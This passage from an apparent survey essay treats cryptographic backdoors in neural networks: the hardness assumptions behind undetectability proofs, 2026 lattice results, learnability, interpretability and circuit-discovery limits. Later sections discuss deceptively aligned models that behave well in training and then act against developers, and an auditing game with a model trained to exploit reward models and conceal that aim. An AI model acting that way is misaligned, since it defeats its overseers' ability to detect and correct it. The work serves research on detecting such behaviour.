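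Sometimes a client can repair suspect random numbers without testing them. *GPM* (2025) studies a backdoor in differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding random noise to published statistics. The planter hides Gaussian pancakes in the noise along a secret direction, and anyone who knows that direction can undo some of the protection. Keeping each noise vector's length but giving it a fresh random direction makes the secret useless. A client could treat the hidden layer of a Fourier network the same way, but only before training, because the output weights depend on that layer. The client would also need a trustworthy source of random directions.

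Certification works best when the client knows exactly how to train the model and is only renting computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues found it much harder to protect a client who also relies on the trainer's expertise, because there is then no agreed procedure to check. Even a proof that the trainer followed every step correctly does not show that the training data were free of poisoned examples.

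## How firm the hardness assumptions are

Nearly all of the impossibility results assume that some mathematical problem is hard, so a better algorithm could overturn most of them. The table lists what each proof assumes and what a solver might gain if that assumption were false.

| Backdoor | What the proof assumes | What a solver might do if this failed |
|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | One-way functions exist | Read the verification key, forge signatures and make triggers |
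| Rigged Fourier features | CLWE is hard, which follows if worst-case lattice problems are | Tell rigged weights from random ones |
| Rigged ReLU units, and trained image classifiers with added noise | Sparse PCA is hard, which follows if planted cliques are hard to find | Tell planted weights from clean ones |
| Colliding inputs: planting leaves almost no trace | Nothing | (No assumption to fail) |
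| Colliding inputs: outsiders can't find collisions | Worst-case lattice problems are hard | Make collisions without the key |
| Circuit with one altered answer | iO and one-way functions exist | Recognize the trigger |
| Obfuscated network | iO and one-way functions exist | Find the backdoor in the circuit |

A lattice problem is hard in the worst case if no efficient algorithm solves it for every lattice. This is a modest claim, since an efficient algorithm could solve the problem for most lattices without refuting it.

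The implications hold in only one direction. An efficient detector for the Fourier backdoor would solve CLWE, and therefore the lattice problems too. But an efficient way to find planted cliques would not necessarily expose a rigged ReLU network, though it would remove the main reason for thinking that nobody can detect one efficiently.

The planted clique problem is also hard in a weaker sense than lattice problems are. A random graph with n points almost never contains a clique much larger than 2 log₂ n, so a solver can detect a larger planted clique by testing every group of points slightly above that size. This takes roughly n^(2 log₂ n) steps. For 1,000 points that is about 10⁶⁰ steps, too many to run, but the number of steps grows far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

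Obfuscation has the most ways to fail, because the 2021 construction by Jain, Lin and Sahai needs several assumptions to hold at once. A large quantum computer could break the one about elliptic curves, though another obfuscator might still be secure.

### Why nobody has proved them

Finding a signature trigger is an NP problem, because anyone with the weights can check a trigger by running the signature checker on it. If NP equaled P, the class of problems that efficient algorithms can solve, finding a trigger would be easy. A proof that the signature backdoor is secure would therefore prove that P and NP differ, which is still an open question. The same argument applies to CLWE and planted cliques.

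Even a proof that P differs from NP might not establish the hardness assumptions that planted backdoors rely on. It would show that some problems have hard instances, but a planter needs instances that are hard when chosen at random. If P equaled NP, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would exist, because an efficient algorithm could find the smallest circuit for any function. One-way functions would not exist, however, and the backdoor proofs need both.

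Cryptographers have no proofs that these problems are hard, so they rely on a record of failed attacks, which is sometimes misleading. *Beyond LWE* (2026), a survey of post-quantum assumptions, describes two schemes that were broken in 2022 after reaching the late rounds of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. An attack on one of them, the signature scheme Rainbow, took an average of 53 hours on a laptop. Claimed attacks can also be wrong. In April 2024 Yilei Chen announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems of the kind behind CLWE, but a step in the argument failed.

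### The two halves of the collision result

The collision backdoor is the exception in the table because half of its guarantee, undetectability, needs no hardness assumption. The distributions of planted and clean networks are nearly identical, so no one could detect planting even if P equaled NP. But anyone could then find collisions, so the backdoor would give the planter no advantage.

The assumption behind the other half could fail slightly without doing much damage. Take a first layer that reduces a million inputs to a thousand numbers, and consider the largest entry of Az, where A is the layer's table of weights and z is a list of +1s and −1s. Ignoring constant factors, the results that Bogdanov and colleagues cite give these sizes:

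- A random z gives about 1,000.
- The best known efficient algorithm gets down to about 32.
- The lattice assumption implies that no efficient algorithm gets much below 1.
- The planted key gives about 10⁻²⁹⁸.

An algorithm that reached 0.001 would refute the assumption, but the planter would still be ahead by a factor of about 10²⁹⁵, before allowing for distortion in the later layers. When the first layer has only a few rows, the proof needs the stronger assumption that lattice problems resist even some algorithms that are much slower than polynomial time.

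### Growing sizes and fixed sizes

All the proofs that use hardness assumptions describe what happens as n grows, which cryptographers call asymptotic security. They don't give the concrete security, which is the amount of computation the best attack needs on one particular instance. A hidden-rule challenge always uses a network of fixed size, so a planter can follow a proven construction exactly and still produce an easy puzzle.

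The LLL tests on the collision backdoor show how this can happen. LLL takes a set of vectors that generates a lattice and repeatedly combines them into shorter ones. It runs in polynomial time, but the vector it finds may be up to 2^((n−1)/2) times as long as the shortest one in the lattice. For n = 50 inputs, that factor is about 24 million, so LLL is guaranteed to find a planted key only if every competing vector is at least that many times longer than the key.

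The smaller Az is, the more the key stands out. In tests by Bogdanov and colleagues, which used three rows for every ten inputs, LLL failed as long as the entries of Az, divided by √n, could be as large as 10^(−m/3), where m is the number of rows. For 50 inputs and 15 rows, this limit is 10⁻⁵, so LLL might find a key with a much smaller Az at that size.

An older trick solves the 50-input puzzle that LLL fails on, so the puzzle isn't safe. The solver splits the 50 signs into two groups of 25, each with 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible settings. The solver lists the partial sums for one group, sorts them, and looks for a setting of the other group whose sum cancels one of them. An ordinary computer can do this. With 100 inputs, each group has about 10¹⁵ settings, so storing the list would take petabytes, which is expensive but possible. With the 784 inputs of the clothing-picture network,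 each group has about 10¹¹⁸ settings, so the trick is useless.

Small sparse-PCA instances are similarly weak. If the planter's secret direction involves 3 of 100 coordinates, there are only 161,700 possible sets of coordinates to test, compared with about 10²⁴² if it involves 100 of 10,000.

The number of inputs can overstate the security of the Fourier backdoor. Collins and colleagues describe a planter who rigs only the coordinates that the key changes and draws the others honestly. For a key that changes 100 of 10,000 coordinates, the proof therefore guarantees only that detection is at least as hard as CLWE in 100 dimensions. Not knowing which coordinates matter makes detection harder, but the proof doesn't show by how much. The smallest version of ML-KEM, NIST's lattice-based encryption standard, uses 512 dimensions. The two problems aren't directly comparable, but a Fourier key with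 512 nonzero entries would have length 45 instead of 20, so increasing security this way makes the trigger more conspicuous. There appear to be no published attacks on small CLWE backdoors that would show the smallest safe size.

### The lattice results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal research version of the company's Claude model found the results, and that Anthropic published proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. One paper gives a new quantum attack, and the other three support the security of lattice cryptography.

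The attack applies to structured lattices, in which one row of random numbers determines several others, whereas in an unstructured problem every random number is independent. For example, the row (3, 1, 4, 2) might be followed by (−2, 3, 1, 4) and then (−4, −2, 3, 1). Each row is the previous one shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign changed. This structure makes keys shorter and computation faster, but gives attackers a pattern to exploit.

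The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, saw the papers two weeks before their release. According to its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack takes quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n), where n is the block size, with an extra factor in the exponent that depends on the number of structured blocks. The running time grows much more slowly than anyone had expected for these problems.

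The formula leaves out factors that are enormous at realistic sizes. ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA both use blocks of size n = 256, for which n^(log₂ n) is only 2⁶⁴. Yet CIRG estimates that attacking even their smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, much more than the best earlier attacks need. These standards also gain security by adding blocks instead of enlarging them, while the attack's advantage appears only as the blocks grow.

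CIRG says that Anthropic reported no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. It counts this as meaningful evidence for the security of unstructured lattices. But Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

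The two backdoors that depend directly on lattice problems both use unstructured lattices. In the Fourier backdoor, each unit's weight vector is drawn independently, and in the collision backdoor, the clean table consists of independent random numbers, so the November attack doesn't weaken either proof. It may affect a signature checker, since the planter can choose any scheme. The post-quantum signatures that Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra hid in images were 2,420 bytes long, the length of an ML-DSA-44 signature, and ML-DSA uses structured lattices. A planter worried about structured lattices could switch to SLH-DSA, a standard that relies on hash functions.

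Quantum attacks matter even if the solver has only a classical computer, because the proof by Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang turns an efficient method for CLWE into a quantum algorithm for lattice problems. If an efficient quantum algorithm for those problems already existed, the proof would no longer be evidence that CLWE is hard. Collins and colleagues cite a later reduction from ordinary learning with errors (LWE), which supports the hardness of CLWE assuming only that lattice problems are hard for classical computers.

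### Classical attacks and a fallen hypothesis

Anthropic's papers contain no new classical attacks, but other researchers have found faster classical algorithms. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives one for unstructured LWE with certain combinations of error size and modulus. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) extends the approach to structured problems.

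The running time is about 2^(n/ln ln n), ignoring constants. The divisor ln ln n grows so slowly that it is only 2.6 when n is a million. The algorithm is faster than exponential search but far from polynomial time, so it doesn't contradict the backdoor proofs, which rule out only polynomial-time solvers.

A second line of attack builds on algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. This 1999 conjecture held that solving 3SAT, a standard logical puzzle with n variables, takes time exponential in n. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation written largely by ChatGPT, turns the new technique into a classical attack on some structured lattice problems, but finds no practical size at which this attack would beat existing methods.

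The 3SAT algorithm shows an extreme gap between asymptotic and concrete security. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's version tries every possible assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is too large for any computer to store. Another old conjecture, that finding three numbers that sum to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps, was refuted in the same month. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that a new algorithm needs about n^1.9992 steps. Ignoring constants, that saves around 1% on a list of a million numbers.

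None of the backdoor proofs assumes either conjecture, but their failure shows that decades of failed attempts to break a hardness assumption are weaker evidence for it than they seemed, particularly when it makes a precise claim about running time. Looser claims have held up better. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that a slightly weaker hypothesis from 1990 is still plausible and supports many of the same results with small changes to the exponents. Most of the backdoor proofs rely on even looser claims, because they assume only that no polynomial-time algorithms exist for the relevant problems. The collision proof for a first layer with few rows is an exception, because it also assumes that some slower algorithms can't solve lattice problems.

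### What a large AI budget changes

More computing power alone does little to weaken the hardness assumptions. With a million times more of it, a solver can search about 20 more bits, and a planter can offset that by lengthening a random secret from 128 bits to 148. More computing power can still break instances of fixed size. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* describes how AI helped to solve two challenge versions of the RSA encryption system by brute force. The much larger version in general use was unaffected.

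AI systems that discover new algorithms are a greater threat, because a longer key may not stop them. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview took a few hours on one server to attack HAWK-256, a small version of a signature scheme that NIST was considering. From two public keys, it recovered secrets that work as signing keys. If a planter had used HAWK-256 in a signature checker, a solver could have read the verification key from the weights, run this attack and made triggers at will.

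Elliptic-curve signatures may now carry a similar risk. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026) that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They have not published the methods, and they say that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the US government's advice that common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts thought. This could expose the triggers of a planter who chose a scheme based on these curves. The theorem would be unaffected, because it requires only that one secure signature scheme exist.

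AI solvers can also look for mistakes in how a planter used a sound assumption. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents generate and test attacks on published cryptographic designs. Eight designs failed, though the underlying hard problem was intact in every case. Some leaked a relation they were supposed to hide, and others drew random numbers from a different distribution than the proof required. A rigged network could fail in the same ways, for instance if the planter's code rounds planted weights differently from clean ones.

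Cryptography also does not protect a secret that someone can guess. Before Anthropic released its lattice papers, Charles Hoskinson, who had been briefed on them, posted a hash of one paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that Michael DeBono recovered the title by having two AI models, Gemini and Fable, guess plausible wordings. The title was 19 words long, but most of them were standard terms in the field.

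## Whether trained knowledge resembles these constructions

In nearly all of the constructions so far, someone deliberately hid a rule by adding a signature checker, rigging the random weights or obfuscating a circuit. But most networks that people want to inspect come from ordinary training, as does most planted behavior in language models. If what a network learns in training is about as hard to recover as a rule hidden by a cryptographer, the impossibility proofs describe the normal case; otherwise they describe an unusual attack. Researchers disagree about which is closer to the truth, and neither side has a proof.

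### Why useful knowledge might be easier to find

The bank's network might contain both a rule that applicants with large debts and small incomes often fail to repay and a password that gets any application approved. The password affects almost no applications, but the repayment rule affects almost all of them, so the bank can observe its effect by changing the income on an application and seeing how the output changes. Backdoors stay hidden because their triggers are rare, or because the planter made a secret choice among a huge number of possibilities. Knowledge that makes a network accurate on everyday data has to affect everyday inputs, and nobody chose it at random.

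Ordinary training also produces no secret key. In a signature backdoor, the key-generation algorithm Gen returns a signing key that the planter keeps, so only the planter can create inputs that trigger the backdoor. Gradient descent returns only weights, and nothing in it rewards behavior that only one person can trigger.

Bogdanov and colleagues observe that a minor change in the implementation of a cryptographic function can destroy its security. Nearly all known systems use exact arithmetic in rigid structures such as finite fields, which networks trained on noisy data can't easily express, and looser designs are almost always insecure. Gradient descent builds a network through many small changes, each of which should reduce the error a little, but half of a hash function doesn't reduce the error at all.

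### What gradient descent cannot learn

Parity functions show how much this limits training. A parity function outputs whether certain positions in a string of bits contain an odd or an even number of 1s. A small network can compute one exactly, since k + 1 hidden units are enough for k positions. Learning one from examples is much harder, because finding only some of the positions doesn't reduce the error. If the rule depends on 50 positions and the network uses only 49, the missing bit makes its answer wrong half of the time, the same as random guessing.

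Michael Kearns formalized this in 1998 by proving that no statistical query algorithm can efficiently learn an unknown parity. These algorithms use only approximate averages over all the examples, never individual examples. Gradient descent fits this description when each step uses the average gradient over the whole dataset. Parities are hard for such algorithms because there are 2ᵈ of them on d bits, any two disagree on exactly half of all inputs, and each average gives very little information about which one is right. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen et al., 2026) cites later work that extends the result to training on small batches, within certain limits on batch size and numerical precision.

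Kearns's theorem shows that every algorithm fails on some parity, but it leaves open whether a particular one, such as the parity of all the bits, might be easy. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved that for any fixed parity, the number of training steps needed grows exponentially with the number of positions. Their result covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, standard random starting weights and some random noise at each step. Learning takes so long because a randomly chosen hidden unit is almost uncorrelated with the parity. By their bound, the typical correlation is below 10⁻⁵ for 100 positions and below 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for 200. The gradient is similarly small, so the noise outweighs it and the weights move at random.

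The formal guarantee applies only at large sizes. With 3,000 inputs, 3,000 hidden units, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a million steps, the guarantee starts at about 2,260 positions, but in practice training already fails at moderate lengths.

Tree tensor networks are a simplified kind of network that combines its inputs step by step up a tree. They can compute any parity, but training them to do so is hard because the error is nearly flat around the half-learned rule. For a parity of n bits, a move of size t away from that point lowers the error by at most about t^(n/2), ignoring constants. With 100 bits and a move of 0.1, that is 10⁻⁵⁰. Furman and colleagues show that the difficulty doesn't come from wrong answers that no small change improves, because every local minimum of the error is a perfect solution, provided that its weights are as small as they can be for the function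 they compute.

Cryptographic functions are even harder to learn, because a network that learned to predict a pseudorandom function from examples would have broken its security.

A rule that gradient descent can't install may still be easy to recover once someone has installed it by hand. For example, a solver can find a parity's positions by solving a system of linear equations, given about as many labeled examples as there are input bits. Whether gradient descent fails also depends on the network. Shoshani and Shamir note that, according to earlier work by Emmanuel Abbe, Colin Sandon and others, gradient descent can learn any parity if the network's design and starting weights are contrived enough. They make the network simulate a general-purpose computer, which then solves the equations. A planter who controlled both the design and the starting weights could therefore install a parity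 by gradient descent.

Language models can also get around this limit by learning an algorithm from documents that describe it, then carrying out the steps in writing or with a code tool. The theorems don't cover this case because they apply only to rules that a network must infer from inputs and their correct answers. Such a model could check a signature without having inferred the checker from examples, but it would still need to store the verification key and the tendency to use it in its weights.

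### How far learnability limits hiding

Successful training is itself an efficient learning algorithm, so anyone with similar examples can rerun it and get nearly the same rule. Both the retraining defense of Christiano and colleagues and Kaneko's theorem about poisoned data rely on this.

For a solver, the argument has practical gaps. Retraining takes data that the solver may not have, and a training run can count as "efficient" even if it took the developer months of computing. More basically, training examples determine a network's answers only on similar inputs. Two training runs with different starting weights could agree on every ordinary application and disagree on bizarre ones. A solver who retrained the network would learn how the new network treats bizarre inputs, which may reveal little about the original. Learnability is therefore good evidence that training can't hide a rule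 that matters for everyday accuracy, but much weaker evidence about a rule that almost never applies.

No one knows exactly what makes practical tasks learnable, either. Furman and colleagues argue that real tasks must have some property that worst-case ones lack, since the same networks can express both. One candidate they cite, from Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, is that the intermediate steps of a learnable task correlate with the final answer. In the loan example, income alone partly predicts repayment, before the network has learned anything about debts. If this is right, it might also help solvers, because parts of such a network would have a noticeable effect on their own, unlike the parts of a parity.

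### Predicting a rule and stating it

A solver may be able to predict what a rule does by retraining without being able to state the rule in terms a person understands, and vice versa. A bank that retrains its network on trusted data can predict the clean answers, but it then has two networks that it can't read. Conversely, "count the 1s in these 50 positions and say whether the total is odd" is a complete statement of a rule that ordinary training can't learn. Similarly, one sentence describes the mechanism of Jane Street's MD5 puzzle, but no amount of training on its outputs would have reproduced it.

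Learnability supports only the first claim. The second needs a separate assumption, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi state one explicitly. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They think this kind of research depends on a conjecture they formulate, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), the group behind the retraining defense, looks for explanations that an algorithm can use to detect unusual behavior or estimate the risk of rare failures. It does so because, according to its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle*, it isn't safe to assume that people will be able to understand the parts of a network that matter for safety.

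The difference affects what a hidden-rule challenge measures. AuditBench asked its agent to describe the planted behavior in words. A solver that could predict all the responses but not summarize them would therefore have failed AuditBench, though it would have won the detection game of Christiano and colleagues.

### Small networks that people have taken apart

Researchers have fully or almost fully recovered some trained algorithms, including ones for matching brackets and for modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. In January 2026 ARC released a collection of small networks to test how far such recovery can go. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes these networks, which have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and were trained on simple tasks. The networks ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

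| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of a version built by hand | ARC's understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Full |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | More or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | 99%, with more hidden units | Partial |

The hand-built version of the smallest network is an example of a recovered algorithm, and it has two hidden units. Given the list (3, 5), it stores 3 in one unit and 0 in the other. It then computes ReLU(5 − 3) = 2 for the first unit and ReLU(3 − 5) = 0 for the second. A positive value in the first unit means the second number is larger, so the network outputs "first position". The trained network does nearly the same thing, but two of its coefficients that should be equal differ by about 1 part in 2,000. ARC used that mismatch to calculate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured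 rate.

ARC counts an explanation as complete if it leaves nothing surprising about the network's success, with surprise measured in bits. For the smallest network, 18 yes-or-no checks on the weights contribute 18 bits, and confirming that two pairs of coefficients nearly match adds about 22 more. The total of about 40 bits is plausibly no more than the selection that training applied to the weights. Checking every case like this works only for tiny networks, since the number of cases grows exponentially with depth.

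In the 432-parameter network, ARC found units that track the largest number so far and others that track the largest number with one position left out. This is a sensible way to find the second largest, and it doesn't resemble cryptography. But the analysis covered only 5 of the 16 hidden units, and most of the others have dense connections that ARC couldn't interpret. ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as one could by testing it on random lists. ARC says success on most of the larger networks would be a major breakthrough.

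These results support both sides. The recovered parts are ordinary algorithms that people can state and even improve. Yet specialists could not fully analyze 432 numbers that nobody had tried to hide. ARC's standard is a complete account of the mechanism, which ARC does not yet have. That is much stricter than the standard of most hidden-rule challenges. Everyone already knows what these networks do, and a solver who didn't could probably guess it from a few dozen queries.

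ARC doesn't think the difficulty is permanent. *Competing with sampling* says that ARC's methods can be expected only to match random testing in the worst case, but should do substantially better on trained networks than any bound ARC can prove.

### Hardness that nobody planted

In Christiano and colleagues' impossibility proof, the planter punctures a pseudorandom function at one input and obfuscates the result. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* says that ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything so precise. ARC considers it much more plausible that a trained network could be "punctured and obfuscated" informally, meaning that it has an isolated exception to its usual behavior and that nobody can follow how it works. ARC thinks most trained networks are already largely obfuscated to the people who study them.

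This warning is reasonable, but it concerns today's methods. Cryptographic obfuscation defeats every efficient algorithm, including those not yet invented. A network that researchers can't interpret in 2026 may or may not have that property.

Bogdanov and colleagues give a proof of the stronger kind for networks that nobody designed to be secure. Even if no one plants a key, every network their collision proof covers has pairs of inputs with almost identical outputs, and no efficient algorithm can find these pairs if lattice problems are hard. They call it remarkable that a component as natural as a random first layer provides cryptographic hardness while the later layers can still learn.

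In the simplest case, the layer has a single row, and the task is to choose signs for its numbers that bring the total close to zero. For a million numbers, and ignoring constant factors in the exponents:

- Some choice of signs brings the total down to about 2^(−1,000,000).
- The best known efficient method, from 1982, reaches about 2^(−400).
- No efficient method can get much below 2^(−8,000) if lattice problems resist even some algorithms slower than polynomial time.

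An ordinary list of random numbers therefore has properties that nobody can exploit efficiently, and no one had to put them there. So cryptographic hardness in a network does not always require a designer.

However, it doesn't show that training hides knowledge, because the collisions exist before training starts and play no part in what the network learns. Anyone can also see the mechanism, a first layer that multiplies the input by a table of numbers. Only the special inputs are hard to find. Finding such inputs could be impossible for any efficient solver, while identifying what the network had learned might be easy.

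### The cost of finding circuits

Many interpretability researchers look for a circuit inside a network, meaning a small set of neurons responsible for some behavior. (This differs from the Boolean circuits in the obfuscation proofs.) A network with 1,000 neurons has about 3 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20 neurons. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether any method can always find a circuit without searching through all the candidate sets. They studied multilayer perceptrons, a basic kind of network that also forms part of every transformer.

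A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same answer as the whole network when all the others are switched off. Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-complete for one particular input. If the circuit must work for all inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which experts believe is harder. Both problems remain hard for shallow networks, and when the circuit can be somewhat larger than the smallest one. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the network's answer is also NP-hard.

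Some weaker goals are easy, such as finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit, which gives the right answer and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. It may also contain many neurons that contribute nothing. If switching off every neuron changes the answer, then switching them off one at a time must reach a first step that changes it. The neurons still on just before that step form a quasi-minimal circuit, because they give the right answer but don't without the neuron removed next. Finding that step doesn't require searching every possible set of neurons.

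Adolfi and colleagues think popular methods find interesting circuits that turn out to be bloated, or that fail on new inputs, because the methods solve the easier problem. For hidden-rule challenges, the difference between a circuit that works on one input and one that works on all inputs matters most. A circuit that reproduces a network's behavior on every ordinary loan application could leave out the neurons that check for the password.

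New methods need less computation but don't close that gap. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, a method for language models. The computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. This is consistent with the hardness results, because an efficient method can return a useful circuit without returning the smallest one, or one that works on every input.

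NP-hardness is a much weaker barrier than cryptographic hardness, because the hard cases might look nothing like trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have structure that makes general methods work well, but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also note that SAT solvers often handle realistic cases well, and that the one-input problems could be translated into SAT. Alex's experience with the MD5 network shows that this approach can fail, though someone had chosen that function to resist search.

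A solver may not need the smallest circuit to work out what a rule does. A circuit of 200 neurons could be enough, even if 150 of them are irrelevant.

### Whether surprising behavior always has an explanation

ARC's optimism comes from a proposal by the mathematician Timothy Gowers that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11% of the digits of π were 3s instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for a cause. ARC has turned this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which scramble a string of bits in a way that can always be undone.

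The circuits take 3n bits and return 3n bits. Surprisingly, no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and under a random scrambling each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that does too. A random scrambling would therefore produce about 1,024 such cases on average, and the chance of it producing none is roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

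Some circuits do have the property, and for simple reasons. A circuit that flips every bit turns the ten zeros at the end into ten ones. The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is always some such reason, and that it is short enough to check. More precisely, it says that an efficient checking algorithm exists which receives a circuit and a proposed explanation, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, the algorithm accepts some explanation of reasonable length;
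- for 99% of random circuits, it accepts no explanation at all.

The 99% leaves room for explanations that fall short of proof. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every true statement of the form "no input does this" has a short proof. Most experts doubt that. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the looser kind of argument ARC has in mind. Such an argument starts from the assumption that things are random unless someone has pointed out a pattern, and it can be revised if another turns up.

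There is little evidence for the conjecture. Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, reports that in experiments with small circuits that had the property, the reason they had it was immediately obvious. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions. This makes the conjecture more important to settle, but does not show whether it is true.

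Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, take a step toward a version of the conjecture for neural networks. Judging whether a behavior is a coincidence requires knowing what a typical random network does. They show that a wide, deep network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs only if its activation function (the function each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs) averages to zero. Tanh meets this condition, but ReLU doesn't unless one subtracts a constant of about 0.4. With plain ReLU, the outputs for different inputs become more alike as the network gets deeper. The surprising property they propose is that none of a chosen set of inputs makes all the outputs negative.

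In their view, if the conjecture is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviors leave detectable structure. If it is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that trained models probably contain some. The second inference seems too strong, because the conjecture covers every circuit with the property. A few contrived circuits without short explanations could make it false, while trained networks might still all have explanations.

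Even if the conjecture is true, it may not help solvers, because it guarantees only that an explanation exists. Suppose a planter builds a circuit with the property and then obfuscates it. The original circuit and the random choices made during obfuscation could serve as the explanation, since anyone who had them could repeat the process and compare the results. A solver would have to find an explanation without them. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* acknowledges that there is no simple intuitive reason to expect that finding explanations is feasible, and calls this step the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is more pessimistic. It argues that an algorithm that builds up an explanation must decide how to divide its limited computing time among the parts of a model, a problem that looks extremely hard and has no known solution.

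### Deceptive models and the record of training

ARC studies backdoors largely because it worries that training could produce a deceptively aligned model without anyone tampering with it. Such a model would behave well during training so that it could act against its developers' wishes once it saw signs that training was over. ARC compares this model to one with a backdoor. The signs that training has ended correspond to the trigger, a model that behaves well everywhere corresponds to the clean model, and the training process corresponds to whoever plants the backdoor.

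At first the comparison favors the defender. Training would correct a deceptive model that misbehaved on more than a very small share of ordinary inputs, so any deception that survives must be rare. Rare changes are the kind that retraining can expose in the detection game.

ARC doubts that this would work on a deceptive model, for two reasons. The game assumes a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's reasoning about its situation would determine when it misbehaves. And whatever made the first model deceptive could also make the retrained models deceptive. All of them would then give the same bad answer, leaving no disagreement for the solver to detect.

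The second objection also applies to rules that nobody would call deceptive. If a bank's data led its network to treat some rare kind of applicant unfairly, a network retrained on similar data would probably do the same, so comparing the two would probably not reveal the fault. Retraining can reveal only behavior that differs from what the data would normally produce.

For the harder case, in which the network is also obfuscated, ARC suggests that a record of training might serve the same purpose as the planter's key, which in the impossibility proof is enough to recognize the trigger. Nobody has such a key for a trained network, but its developers can keep the data, the starting weights, the random choices and copies of the model from each stage of training. These records give them information about the whole construction that the solver in the proof lacks.

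The suggestion is promising but unproven. The key in the proof is a short string, and the solver knows exactly how to use it. A large model's training record would be vast, and no one knows how to turn it into a test for a particular input. Still, even a small part of the record can help, as the public base model did in Jane Street's contest.

### What evidence would move each side

People who expect trained knowledge to be readable would have to reconsider if ordinary training, with standard starting weights and natural data, produced a useful skill that nobody could reproduce by training again. A proof that finding circuits is hard in typical trained networks, not just in the worst cases, would also be strong evidence against their view, as would a disproof of the no-coincidence conjecture that relied on networks like those training produces. More examples of hand-built obfuscation would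 not be evidence against it, since both sides already accept that such networks can exist.

People who expect training to produce circuits that are hard to find should change their minds if an automatic method explained ARC's 432-parameter network and kept working on larger networks. A few more explanations worked out by hand would matter less, because the effort they take rises steeply with network size. Theoretical work could also change their minds. If researchers identified the property that makes real tasks learnable, they could ask whether it also makes the resulting circuits easy to find.

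A hidden-rule challenge could test ARC's reply about training records more directly. The organizer would train rules into several models, then give one group of solvers only the finished weights and another group the training data and intermediate copies of the models as well. The planted examples would have to be hard to spot in the data, or the second group could read the rule from them. If the second group still did no better than the first, the training record would be a poor substitute for a key, at least with current methods.

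## What past failures to find planted behavior turned out to mean

Most past failures to find planted behavior don't seem to come from the limits that cryptographers have proved, because later attempts on the same models have mostly succeeded. In several tests since 2025, researchers planted behavior in language models by ordinary training, failed to find it with one method, and then found it with another method, more access or more persistence. A few failures still have no clear explanation.

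### The hidden objective

In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game, a contest in which investigators look for a problem planted in a model. The company had trained the model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. The objective led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. Four teams of people investigated without knowing the objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three found it.

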